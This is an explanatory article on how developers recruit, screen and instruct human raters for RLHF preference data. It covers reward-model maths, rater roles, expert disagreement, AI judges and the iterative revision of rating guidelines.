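# Working with human raters of AI responses: expertise, disagreement, bias and drift in preference data

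## How people's ratings train a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but the model will reproduce the abuse and nonsense in that text as readily as the good advice. Developers therefore train it further, partly on the judgments of raters, people they pay to compare or grade the model's responses. A comparison is one judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A collection of comparisons or grades is called preference data.

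The best-known way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can still tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert (2025) notes that people find this comparison far easier than writing a good answer themselves. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revised February 2026), covers the method from its origins through each stage of training.

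*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of what raters are for, divides the simplest version of RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank responses. The developer then combines the rankings where several people judged the same responses. Next, a reward model learns from these rankings to score any response as the raters would. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

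### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Suppose a user asks for a funny toast for a colleague who is retiring at 67, and the developer's current model generates two. Toast A jokes about memory lapses and afternoon naps, while toast B is warm but rather dull. The rater sees the request and both toasts on one screen and marks a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, but the interface Anthropic used in 2022 had eight points, so raters had to favor one response. It also let them add notes and grade the conversation as a whole.

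Both toasts come from the model in training or a closely related model. Models phrase things differently, and Lambert reports that comparisons between responses from the current family of models matter a good deal for effective training. Preference data therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, and the developer has to collect new comparisons from raters.

According to Lambert, the usual next step is to discard the strength of the preference and record only which toast was "chosen" and which was "rejected". Meta kept the strength for its Llama 2 model in 2023, by requiring a wider gap in score where the preference was strong, but dropped this for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank at larger scale. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that toast to the other one on the screen, so both may be poor.

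The reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and response together. The standard rule for fitting that number goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula:

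P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If ten raters judge the toasts and seven prefer A, the formula fits their votes when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, which means the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The votes determine only this gap, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit as well as scores of 10.85 and 10.

In practice the developer finds this gap by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). For the ten votes on the toasts, the average loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero and 0.61 when it is 0.85. At a gap of 3 it rises to 0.95, because the model then gives the three votes for B a very low probability. If the developer instead records only the majority winner, A, the loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the gap grows.

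The formula assumes that every response has a single underlying strength and that the votes are noisy measurements of it. It gives the same gap of 0.85 whether ten people all find the choice close and pick toast A seven times in ten, or seven people love toast A and three find it insulting. These cases can't be told apart from the score, and other ways of combining ratings exist largely to distinguish them.

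Some projects collect whole rankings. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are far from independent because they share a prompt, so OpenAI grouped them in training and averaged their loss. Otherwise, the reward model overfits, and prompts with many responses dominate training.

In the last stage, the language model generates responses to a large supply of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads most of these responses. If raters slightly favored the longer toast, the reward model will have learned that preference, and training will push the language model towards longer responses on every prompt. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate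 reward model and trains the language model directly on the same human comparisons.

### Forms of feedback and the people in the chain

A comparison is one of several things a developer can ask of a rater.

| Form | What the rater does with the request for a toast | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two toasts | Fits the gap between their scores |
| Numerical grade | Gives one toast 4 out of 5 | Often kept as side information; a high-graded and a lower-graded toast can also form a pair |
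| Rubric | Checks one toast against separate weighted criteria, such as "names the colleague" or "avoids jokes about health" | The weighted total can serve as the reward |
| Demonstration | Writes a good toast | The model learns to imitate it, usually before any training on comparisons |

Each of these forms loses different information. A comparison does not show whether either toast is good, and a grade depends on what each rater means by a 4. A rubric shows the raters' reasons. Two raters who disagree about the toasts may agree on every criterion and differ only over how much a joke about health should count. Much of early post-training, the work that follows pre-training, relied on demonstrations. These need not come from the model being trained, so they do not go stale in the same way.

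The developer writes the guidelines, the instructions that tell raters what counts as better. A vendor, a company that recruits, pays and manages raters, usually stands between the developer and the people doing the work. On many projects a reviewer checks samples of the raters' judgments before the vendor delivers them. Lambert describes a small contract as about $500,000 of data over six weeks, in weekly batches. The developer expects to throw away more of the early batches and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, though a team new to the work may see no improvement at all. The contract can also settle how the vendor treats its workers. Anthropic sets its wellness standards for crowd workers in procurement contracts, according to a passage from its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces. (A system card is the document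 that a developer publishes about a model's training, abilities and risks.)

### Human ratings beside AI judges and automatic checks

When a program can check a response, developers don't need raters to judge it. In mathematics, the chosen response can be the one with the correct result, and a program can also check instructions with a testable condition, such as a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Open-ended work, such as a toast, has no such test, so developers can choose between human raters and AI judges, which are language models that receive instructions and two responses and return a verdict. Coyne cites early studies in which training on AI judgments roughly matched or beat training on human ones on benchmarks, at much lower cost. Lambert writes that AI judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on tests of reward models, though the work he cites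 dates from 2024 and 2025 and the judges have improved since.

Several research designs from 2026 still use human comparisons but apply them less directly to the model being trained. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and a second to judge responses by it, and rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer on three signals, only one of which rests directly on human comparisons. That signal is whether the rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. The finished rubrics then supply the reward for a system that writes research reports.

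The human vote still has influence in these designs. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair, and a verifier checks that a rubric supports the rater's original preference before it enters the collection. If the rater chose badly, a rubric that supports the bad choice is more likely to pass, and an AI judge then applies it to responses the rater never saw.

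It is hard to tell how far the large developers have replaced human preference judgments with AI ones. *Anthropic*, an online digest of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work that Anthropic gives to data work platforms. So at least one leading developer still reports buying human preference judgments. OpenAI credits the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by human raters, AI judges or checking programs. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He finds that, apart from preference data, developers now buy human work mainly to write prompts and to tackle tasks at the edge of what models can do.

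The official disclosures add little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under the European Union's AI Act, names the OpenAI models that generated synthetic data. Its passage on data that people made to order is only two sentences long. It states that OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and gives the example of experienced professionals producing samples of real-world knowledge work. The filing does not give the number of raters, include any guidelines or mention comparisons. The section on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is less than a page long.

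*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, including disclosure of the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions for creating it, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The two averages are not directly comparable because the index changed its indicators and list of companies, but the 2025 average is clearly low. Open models do not fill the gap either. As of 2026, Lambert knows of none that comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Much of the detailed public evidence on rating practice therefore comes from academic studies and from papers that developers published in 2022 or earlier.

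### What a rater's vote stands for

Seven raters preferred the toast with the jokes about age, and three preferred the gentle one. How a developer should treat the minority's preference depends on what the raters were there to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

Raters may be asked to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The right answer is then whatever the designers would have said, however the raters voted. If company policy rules out jokes about ageing, the seven raters were wrong, and the fitted gap of 0.85 has the wrong sign. The designers overrule those raters, clarify the guidelines, and may drop raters who keep diverging. OpenAI described InstructGPT this way in 2022, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

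Raters may instead supply evidence that the designers lack, and how their votes should be counted depends on the question. Suppose the question is whether the jokes would hurt the retiring colleague. If each rater is right more often than not and judges independently, a majority is more reliable than one person. For example, nine raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time. But if the three dissenters are the only raters over 60, they may be better placed to foresee the hurt, and their votes could reasonably outweigh the other seven. If the question is how the public would receive the toast, the developer should record the share of votes as well as the winner, because the question is about how opinion divides. Ten people are too few to estimate that share well. Even if they were a random sample, three votes out of ten are compatible with anything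 from about 7% to 65% of the public preferring toast B.

In the third role, raters hold authority as representatives of the public. Toast A wins seven to three because a group with the authority to decide has voted under a rule fixed in advance, and the designers must accept the result even if they think it mistaken. A fair rule might still give extra weight to a minority that would otherwise lose every time. Coyne concedes that a lone rater lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and designers who have agreed to be bound by the result. He responds to the objection that raters answer to the people who set up the process by arguing that governments also create independent agencies that then supervise those governments. The comparison makes the raters' position look somewhat stronger than it is, since an agency normally has legal protection from the government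 that created it and a rater on a vendor's contract has nothing similar.

Problems arise when a project mixes the roles. A developer that recruits a representative panel and then removes the members who disagree with its researchers defeats the purpose of recruiting it. If guidelines ask only for the more "helpful" or "harmless" response, raters have to guess whose standard to apply, so one applies company policy, another their own view, and a third their estimate of what the public would prefer. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, which is plausible, but he does not test it. He also warns that developers who claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control themselves appear to hand over responsibility that they still hold.

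Coyne advises splitting the rating task by the kind of standard behind each question. A dispute over a medication dose calls for evidence from people who know the subject, and a dispute over offensiveness calls for evidence about the community's views. Designers should mostly decide tone of voice, and representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a side in a political controversy. The toast needs at least two sets of ratings, because it raises questions of both tone and offence, and someone then has to weigh the resulting scores against each other. Coyne doesn't say how to weigh them, but observes that whoever does so will again have to decide whether to defer to designers, evidence or representatives.

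## Choosing raters, and what expertise changes

Developers usually need different raters for different prompts. A pharmacist can check a response about the dose of a blood thinner, but most other people can't. A request to shorten an email needs someone who reads carefully and knows the guidelines. A question about abortion may need a sample of the public, because the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. If the user asked for a list of exactly seven items, an AI judge or a short program can check the response at almost no cost.

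The three rater roles Coyne distinguishes lead to different hiring rules. Raters who extend the designers' judgment should be likely to reproduce it. Raters who supply evidence about facts should know the subject, and the developer may exclude people who don't. People polled for community opinion need no qualifications, and neither do members of a representative panel with the authority to decide.

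The choice of raters sometimes depends on who is allowed to see the data. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a company adapts a model to its own confidential documents, its subject experts may be the only people with access to the full data.

### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

Developers look for the comparisons where a human label is worth its higher cost. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any mixture of the two. A router then chose the mixture with the highest predicted performance. On RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to pick the better response, reward models trained on the chosen mixture beat those trained on only human or only AI labels by 7–13%.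 Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

The size of that gain depends on the test. Miranda and colleagues saw gains of only 2–3% on other benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench above a score of about 80 did not reliably carry over to newer tests. A router tuned to one benchmark may therefore send people the prompts that raise the score on that benchmark, which are not necessarily the ones where users most need human judgment.

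Xu and colleagues route comparisons by looking for labels that are hard for a reward model to learn. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first labels every comparison. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then subtract its score for the response GPT-4o rejected from its score for the one GPT-4o chose. A large positive difference means the label fits the general pattern. A difference near zero means the pair shows none of the features that decided other pairs, and a strongly negative difference means the label contradicts the pattern.

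The method keeps the labels with large positive gaps and reverses those with the most negative gaps without human review. People judge the pairs whose gaps are just above the most negative. Their answers go back into the training data, each repeated four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them, and the cycle starts again. On a dataset of assistant conversations, human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels spread at random raised accuracy much less.

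These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the "human" answers came from existing datasets and Xu and colleagues had already altered them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted with its scores, which were 25% of those for conversations and 20% of those for summaries. They used the altered labels as the answer key. Matching this key is easier than matching people's own ratings, because the method also uses a reward model to find mistakes. Altering the labels had some justification, since language models trained on the altered labels performed better than models trained on the originals, but an AI judge made that assessment too.

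This method can also miss mistakes that the AI judge makes consistently, because the reward model learns them as part of the pattern and those comparisons never go to a person. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than one comparison in a thousand. It might reveal a judge that gets the whole task wrong, but it would probably miss one that is wrong only about children's doses, so a developer using this method should also have specialists check a random sample from each field.

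The saving from using fewer human labels is also smaller than it looks. Xu and colleagues observe that mistakes in the original human labels tend to occur in the hard pairs, which are the ones their method sends to people. A developer who buys 94% fewer judgments may therefore need to spend more on each one.

Before using an AI judge for a class of prompts, a developer can compare its verdicts with people's on the same items. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons and with AI judges on roughly 80–90%. This suggests an AI judge could replace one of the people with little loss. The AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%, but that agreement is less useful as a check because models built in similar ways can share mistakes.

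In a small exercise for *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three senior doctoral students in natural language processing judged 50 comparisons that the study's ten best reward models had most often got wrong. The students' majority verdict matched the recorded answer 98% of the time. This indicates that the recorded answers were mostly sound and that many models shared errors that people with the right training did not make.

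AI labels can also agree closely with human labels on average and still add little. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model and used different methods to select further training comparisons from public datasets. Selection by AI judges alone raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while selection by people raised it by 2.3. When the AI judges could see similar pairs that people had already labelled, their selections raised the score by 0.9 points more than those of unaided judges. This is probably because most pairs are easy, so a judge can agree with people on nearly all of them and still fail on the few that would improve the reward model. The experiment covered one round of data collection with AI judges from 2025, and current ones may do better.

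*MM-RLHF* (2025), which presents a preference dataset for models that handle images as well as text, similarly argues that human raters are most useful when a question is ambiguous or incomplete, or when two responses are very close. Those are sensible places to begin, but a developer should test them on its own prompts, since the cases that need human raters change with every new AI judge.

### How OpenAI screened a small team

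For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Applicants took four tests.

| Test | What applicants did | What it selected for |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political ones | Noticing the same sensitive material as the researchers |
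| Ranking | Put several responses to the same prompt in order of overall quality | Sharing the researchers' sense of quality |
| Writing | Answered a few delicate prompts, and researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7 | Tact and skill in writing |
| Self-assessment | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech | A team that could cover many areas between them |

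OpenAI used the self-assessment because it wanted raters who could between them recognise what would offend many different groups, but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria. Flagging and ranking each had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with researchers, and the writing test had a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. OpenAI used judgment to make the final selection, because it could not set a pass mark for how comfortable someone feels.

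A 75% cutoff is stricter than it looks. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, its researchers agreed with each other only about 73% (±4 points) of the time. Unless the screening items were unusually clear, an applicant who judged quality as well as the researchers did could easily have failed. Before setting such a cutoff, a developer should check how often its own staff agree with each other on the test.

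None of the tests measured subject knowledge. That made sense when about 57% of the prompts were open-ended writing and brainstorming, but the same tests would be a poor way to choose people to check a tax calculation.

OpenAI also hired unscreened raters from the same vendors and used their votes only to evaluate the finished models. These raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with each other slightly more (77% of the time, against 73%). Screening therefore seems to have changed little for ordinary comparisons. It may have mattered more for sensitive material, which was its main purpose, but these overall figures don't measure that separately.

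In another check, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the votes of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and the votes of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but the raters all came from the same narrow workforce, so the result is weak evidence that the models would predict the preferences of people from other backgrounds. Of the 19 raters who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

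### Recruiting a sample of the public

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) wanted to learn how people differ, so for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* they recruited a varied group of raters and gave them no test of judgment and no guidelines on what makes a response good. Adults who could take part in English qualified. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes.

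Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific. It could supply samples of at least 300 people that matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but only for Britain and the United States. Most of its workers elsewhere were in Europe and North America, and the most active workforces would have filled a single study open to everyone. The researchers therefore set up 33 separate national studies, gave each a quota so that world regions would have similar numbers, and balanced the sexes where they could.

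Participants completed a survey about their background, values and experience of AI. They then held conversations on topics they chose, though some conversations had to concern their values or a controversial subject. They used a slider to score responses from up to four models. Because each score is linked to a pseudonymous profile, researchers can later examine whose preferences a result reflects, which they can't do with OpenAI's aggregate figures for InstructGPT.

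The sample still overrepresented white, Western and educated people relative to the world's population, and it included only English speakers. Even the two census-matched samples were somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct this. Britain and the United States account for at least 600 of the 1,500 people, so the other countries of birth have on average only about a dozen each. PRISM can show that people from many places disagree, but a dozen people are too few to represent a country's opinion.

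When the survey asked how important it is that AI responses be factual, fluent and helpful, participants gave average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average was 54 for whether an AI should reflect their own values, with answers spread widely on both sides. Developers therefore gain little from asking more members of the public whether they want factual accuracy, and should look for raters who can recognise it. When a response depends on values, a different set of raters may well produce a different result.

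Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Its researchers first surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in those countries, and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. Better recruitment can't solve this problem, because if both responses express the same outlook, a conservative rater in India and a liberal one in France can only choose between two versions of it. The researchers therefore generated sets of responses designed to differ from each other. PRISM has a milder form of the problem, since after the opening turn of a conversation both responses came from the same model, and participants gave them more similar scores.

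### Comparing expert and general raters

Few tests give the same items to both expert and non-expert raters, and "expert" does not always mean someone who knows the field. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups on 209 items, each with a prompt and two responses, in subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The "expert group" consisted of highly educated employees who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, and the other group came from the general public. Both groups could rate one response as better than, worse than or equal to the other.

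The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the items and opposite verdicts on 4.5% (about nine items). On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie. Annotation training therefore had far more effect on whether raters thought a difference was worth recording than on which response they preferred. This is fairly good news for developers who want cheaper raters to produce the binary "chosen" and "rejected" labels that most reward models learn from. They should still read the items with opposite verdicts, since an opposite verdict on a drug interaction matters more than dozens of disputed ties about style.

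However, Yan and colleagues do not report how often two people in the trained group would agree, so the 70% can't show how much of the difference came from training. A better design gives each item to two experts and a general rater, all working separately. If the experts agree with each other on 75% of items and with the general rater on 70%, expertise accounts for about five points of the disagreement, and the developer can judge whether that justifies the extra cost of using experts.

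The same paper also compares human raters with an AI judge, mainly GPT-4, but its headline comparison is misleading. The main text compares 70% agreement between the trained and public groups with 64% agreement between the AI judge and the trained group. The 64% comes from a separate set of 85 items, chosen mainly because the two human groups had disagreed on them, so it was bound to be lower. On those items, the AI judge agreed with the public group only 44% of the time. When the two groups disagreed, it matched the trained group more often.

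### When experts disagree

Specialists in the same field also disagree. GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, covers work such as legal briefs and nursing plans from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals from the same occupation compared the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Pairs of professionals agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time.

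In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a more sensitive task, in which psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious situations, such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Their agreement with each other ranged from 71% to 77%, close to the 70% between Yan and colleagues' trained and public raters. The items and scales differ too much for a strict comparison, but when experts also disagree this often, a 70% match with an expert does not by itself show that general raters are incompetent.

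A little arithmetic shows what this does to the idea of an expert answer key. Suppose that every item has one correct answer out of two, and that each expert finds it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 71% implies that each expert's accuracy, q, is about 0.82, and an agreement of 77% implies about 0.87. If the developer uses one such expert's answers as the answer key, a rater who is always right will appear wrong on 13–18% of items. Taking the majority answer of three experts with q = 0.82 raises the key's accuracy to about 92%.

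Real experts are less independent than the formula assumes. Clinicians who trained on the same textbook share its errors, so they agree more often and the answer key is less accurate than the formula implies. Other items may have no single correct answer. Psychiatrists can reasonably differ over whether a response to a frightened user should suggest a crisis line at once or ask another question first, and a majority vote of three shows only which approach is more common among those three. When an item has a correct answer, such as a medication dose, the developer should collect several expert verdicts and have someone check the disputed ones against a reference. When experts reasonably differ, as with the crisis line, it should keep the disagreement in the data and decide which approach it wants.

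### Raters outside their field

Sometimes there are too few specialists to rate every prompt. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors who rated responses from Google's Gemini models for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, could no longer skip a prompt for lack of expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip prompts that were missing information or that contained harmful material requiring special consent. Some contractors worried that people with no medical background would now be judging responses about rare diseases.

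Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It added that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. This answers part of the worry, because someone with no medical training can tell whether an explanation of a rare disease is clear, and a separate score for clarity would be useful. But if an overall score mixes clarity with accuracy, a fluent but wrong answer can score well, and the average will not reveal the error. The notes help only if someone uses them to discount the accuracy ratings. The report does not establish how Google used them, or that Gemini became less accurate as a result.

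With the old skip button, the company could also see which prompts its raters could not judge. A developer that keeps the button can send skipped prompts to specialists and see which fields it needs to recruit for. If raters skip too much because difficult prompts take longer, the developer can pay them for the extra time.

Better guidelines and tools can also extend what a general rater can judge. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons, each under different conditions. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also saw a description of the task and specific guidelines for each item. The full procedure, which added search engines and AI assistants, produced a gain of 3.2 points. It required raters to search when a response made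 factual claims and to have a model run any code, but they could not leave the judgment to an AI.

Reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided judgment could be zero, but the gain from the full procedure is well above that margin. Liu and colleagues did not include a group of specialists, so it is not known how much of the gap between these raters and specialists the tools close. The tools should help most with claims that a rater can look up, such as the maximum dose of a common drug, and least when a rater would not know there is anything to look up.

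## Writing and revising the guidelines with raters

Before writing guidelines, a developer has to decide whether raters should apply its standard or report their own view. A rater can honestly answer yes to both "Is this joke acceptable under our policy on politicians?" and "Do you find this joke offensive?" Guidelines that don't make this choice clear lead to the guesswork that Coyne describes.

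### One standard or the rater's own view

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call guidelines prescriptive if every rater must apply one written standard, and descriptive if raters are invited to give their own opinions.

Prescriptive guidelines suit a developer that knows how it wants the model to behave. A social media company, for example, needs raters to label posts by its content policy, even if they disagree with that policy. When raters' labels differ, either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and the company can fix both problems. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But someone has to choose whose view to encode, and the guidelines can grow very long. Those for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

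Descriptive guidelines suit a developer that wants to know how opinion is divided, for instance to estimate how many users would accept a response. Measuring that division takes many raters per item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity judgments from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Without a standard to check ratings against, the developer also can't easily tell a sincere minority view from a careless rating.

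To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but with different instructions. The last column shows chance-corrected agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
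| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. A developer that asks for "the more helpful response" and adds a one-line definition is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, and two or three raters per item are too few for an opinion survey.

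Raters can agree closely while applying a poor standard. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers focused so closely on agreement that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, though few viewers would group the two together. Kraus and Kroll conclude that guidelines should not try to define a vague concept exhaustively, and that raters should sometimes rely on their ordinary understanding of it.

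This advice seems to conflict with the hate speech experiment, where detail was decisive. How much detail to include depends on who has the authority to set the standard. A company can define, in as much detail as it likes, what counts as too long an answer in its own product. But it has no authority over what the public finds violent, and a precise definition would only hide the public's view. This fits Coyne's distinction between raters who extend the designers' judgment and raters who supply evidence about a community. A question about a medication dose fits neither description well, since guidelines can specify how a pharmacist should check the dose but can't determine what the dose is.

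One project can use both kinds of guidelines if it shows raters the questions for each kind separately. A rater might first judge whether a joke breaks the policy and then report whether it offended them.

### The revision loop

Prescriptive guidelines improve through a loop in which raters find the faults and help to repair them:

1. Draft a clause, with an example of a response on each side of the line.
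2. Give each item in a pilot set to two raters who work separately, and ask them to note which clause decided their choice.
3. Collect the items they dispute and the questions they asked.
4. Have a named person adjudicate each disputed item and write down the reason.
5. Rewrite the clause with the raters who disagreed, and give the guidelines a new version number.
6. Have raters judge a new sample under the new version, then return to step 3.

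In an invented example, version 1.0 of a project's guidelines includes this clause on length: "Prefer the more complete response. Do not mark a response down for being long." Two raters judge 60 pilot items and disagree on 15. Kraus and Kroll recommend asking whether such disagreements come from the design of the task, from mistakes or ambiguities in the guidelines, or from personal judgments that no clarification would remove. Of the 15, three come from a confusing screen, four are matters of taste, and eight concern length.

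One of the eight is a question about how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A gives the time and a tip about cold water. Response B gives the same advice, then four paragraphs on the nutrition and history of eggs. The first rater chose B because it contained more. The second chose A because she took "complete" to mean that a response answers the whole question, which both did. Neither rater made a mistake, so neither should lose marks for accuracy. The adjudicator decides for A, and the clause in version 1.1 becomes: "Prefer a longer response only if the extra text helps to answer the user's question. If both answer it equally well, prefer the shorter one."

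In the second round, a user asks how much bleach to add to a bucket of water to mop the bathroom floor. Both responses give the same correct amount, but Response B adds a warning never to mix bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. One rater follows version 1.1 literally and picks A, since the user asked only about the amount. The other picks B, because the warning could prevent an injury. The adjudicator agrees with the second rater, so version 1.2 allows extra text that helps to answer the question "or warns of a serious risk that the user may not have considered".

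The people who drafted the rule about length weren't thinking about safety, and more questions about eggs would not have brought it up. Raters will disagree about version 1.2 too, probably over whether a wet floor is a serious risk. After several rounds of revision, a clause can become a list of exceptions that raters struggle to remember. When several exceptions share a reason, the developer should state that reason and keep the best cases as examples.

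The new sample in step 6 needs mostly new items, because raters who see the egg question again may just remember the ruling. It should also include some items on which raters agreed before, because a rewritten clause can worsen judgments on cases the old wording handled well. In the invented project, version 1.1 might have done this for requests for long essays, where a shorter response is often worse.

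A pilot of this size can reveal faults but is too small to measure progress reliably. If agreement rises from 45 of 60 items to 51 of a new 60, the gain is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The developer can learn more from reading the remaining disputes than from the change in the number of agreements.

Each judgment should carry the version number of the guidelines the rater used, because a new version can change how people rate the same response. The version record should also name the disputed item that prompted each change. Otherwise, someone simplifying a clause may delete a phrase, such as one about serious risks, without knowing why it was added.

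### Why nobody can finish the guidelines in advance

People often don't know their own criteria until they have seen some responses, though a more careful author might have foreseen the bleach question. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people set up automatic checks on a model's output. The practitioners chose or wrote criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen returned the checks that most closely matched their grades. Most worked on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

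The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

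People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Reading examples first helps. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful, and another regretted not doing so and suggested that everyone look at 20 examples first. But even those who graded first later refined their criteria.

The study also shows that people can mean different things by the same criterion. All participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to leave out "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check for the hashtag character, which matched only the second person's grades. An example of the desired output would have shown the difference immediately.

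A study of nine people in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes can't show how common criteria drift is on a paid rating project. The participants also wrote their own criteria, whereas raters usually apply a developer's, which may make drift harder to notice. A practitioner who loosens a criterion from "all" to "most" can rewrite it, but if a rater does the same without telling anyone, the only sign is some unexplained disagreement.

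Pressure to be consistent can make this worse. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade that they did not think it deserved, to match earlier grades. A vendor that scores raters on consistency gives them a reason to do the same. Raters should be able to reopen earlier judgments and record why they changed their minds. Three participants also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single overall grade, so asking a separate question about each important criterion may make grading easier.

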